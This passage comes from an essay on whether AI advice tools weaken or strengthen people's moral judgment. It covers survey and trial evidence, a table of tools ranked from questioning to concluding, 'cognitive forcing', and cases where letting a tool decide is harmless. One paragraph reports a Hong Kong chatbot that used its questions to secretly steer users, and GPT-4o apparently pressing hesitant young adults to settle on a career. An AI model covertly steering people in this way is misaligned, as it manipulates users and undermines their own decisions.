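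This survey can't show that AI weakens thinking, although many people cite it as evidence that it does. Lee and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they couldn't see whether anyone's skill changed. The link between confidence in the AI and less critical thinking could have several causes. Trusting the AI may make people careless. People who dislike checking may persuade themselves that the AI is reliable. Or the task may be easy, so the AI does it well, people are right to trust it, and there is little to think about.

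Self-reports can also be inaccurate about how much people thought. People who barely thought about a task may not have noticed that it needed any thought, and lack of awareness was one of the obstacles participants described. Others may have thought hard without any visible sign of it. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI's text unedited may have judged carefully that it needed no editing. People are also bad at judging how much something has influenced them, as the first trolley experiment showed.

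Experiments avoid these problems, but *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) describes it as still an open question which features of AI cause people to think more or less critically. Studies that take the AI away afterwards, such as the school trial in Turkey, have mostly tested schoolwork, and they ended soon after the lesson.

Longer studies have looked at how people feel. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found a lasting benefit to psychological health or wellbeing. But a person could decide more wisely without feeling happier. The paper by Luettgau and colleagues is titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, and if people follow advice this readily, its quality matters a great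 deal. Anthropic's own data show that conversations with a moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, at least among those that users rated. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the same people were handing over more of their judgment or different people were leaving ratings.

### From questioning to concluding

The table arranges eight of the cases roughly by how much they leave to the person, starting with the most.

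| Case | What the AI does | What the person still does | Results afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Reflector | Asks about her view | Finds her reasons and concludes | Better discussions minutes later |
| Confidence Interval | Reflects her reasons back | Decides what matters | No test reported |
| PhilLit | Finds and summarises arguments | Weighs them | No test reported |
| Consider | Argues against her view | Answers and concludes | No test reported |
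| Habermas Machine | Drafts a group's statement | Supplies an opinion, criticises and votes | No test reported |
| Conspiracy dialogues | Argues for a conclusion chosen beforehand | Accepts or rejects it | Small, uncertain effects on other theories |
| Artificial Moral Advisor | Ranks options by her principles | Supplies the principles and chooses | Never built |
| ChatGPT on the trolley problem | Gives a verdict | Accepts or rejects it | No test reported |

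Ordinary chatbots have no fixed place in this order, because they will question, argue or conclude depending on what the user asks for.

People often claim that tools near the top of such a table strengthen judgment and tools near the bottom replace it. The logic experiment by Danry and colleagues, the school trial in Turkey and the test of the Reflector by Li and colleagues give this some support, because they suggest that questions help people at the time, or at least do less harm than answers. None shows that a questioning tool made anyone better at moral decisions months later.

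The claim also has clear exceptions. The Hong Kong chatbot would belong at the top of the table by its form, yet it used its questions to secretly steer people. They would probably have resisted a plain verdict more easily, because they would have known what to argue with. A tool that asks questions can also steer people without a hidden aim, as GPT-4o may have done when it kept pressing hesitant young adults to decide on a career.

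An AI's verdict can make people think harder. In Giubilini and Savulescu's example, a utilitarian does so when she hears what her principles require. People also learned more from the AI that explained how its answer differed from the one it predicted they would give. If a program advised Ruth to keep her father at home and told her it predicted she would disagree, she would have to work out why she did.

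What a person does before seeing the answer may matter more than whether the tool asks questions or gives a conclusion. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which means making people do something before they can accept an AI's output. People who had to wait for the output or interact with it accepted wrong recommendations less often than people who got simple explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that explanations alone don't solve the problem. A tool that gives conclusions could ask Owen to write down what he would do about Pat and why, then show its own verdict beside his. Several of the Cosmos projects already ask for the user's view first.

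For moral decisions, this is a guess, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could give everyone the same verdict, have half write down their own answer first, and compare how the two groups handle a new case without AI. The practical obstacle is that people like to skip effort. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which users preferred the automatic version of an AI assistant because it was easier, although it helped their thinking less.

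### When it is fine to let the tool decide

Some substitution is harmless. Ruth can let a program choose which pharmacy to use, because little depends on it and she can easily change her mind. She can also take facts on trust from a source with a good record. On the evening after her father's fall, she would be sensible to accept the advice not to decide that night, even if she doesn't feel like waiting. The advice commits her to nothing, and she can judge it better in the morning. Advice to break her promise is different, because she couldn't easily undo the move and has no way to check that the program judges promises better than she does.

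Sharma and colleagues say that when someone is in acute crisis, keeping her safe should come before empowering her, and that a chatbot that tried to build her autonomy at that moment could do harm. A person can also agree in advance to be overruled. If Ruth asks a program to hold her angry messages until morning, the program is carrying out a decision she made when she was calm.

The effect of handing over judgment depends on who does it. Owen has run a business for years, so he still has skill to fall back on if he follows a chatbot's advice about Pat now and then. A nineteen-year-old who asks it how to treat every friend and flatmate may never build that skill, which was Vallor's worry about the young. But some people who asked Claude for guidance said they couldn't reach or afford a professional. For them, an answer they don't fully understand may still be better than the one they would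 have reached alone and frightened.

A user may be happy to let a tool replace her judgment, but the people her decision affects may not accept it. Ruth might be content to follow a program, but her father has to live where she puts him, and he can fairly expect her to give him reasons she believes. Sharma and colleagues compare chatbots with doctors, who also have power over what a patient knows and which treatments she can get. Because of the risk that power creates, doctors are trained in ethics and bound by rules that protect the patient's say. A doctor is also accountable for his advice, whereas someone who passes on a chatbot's verdict is accountable for it herself, even if she doesn't understand it.

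The case against letting a tool replace a person's judgment is strongest when the person's role is to judge. If a juror votes to convict because a chatbot told her to, she wrongs the defendant even if he is guilty. He was entitled to the judgment of people who had heard the evidence and made up their own minds.
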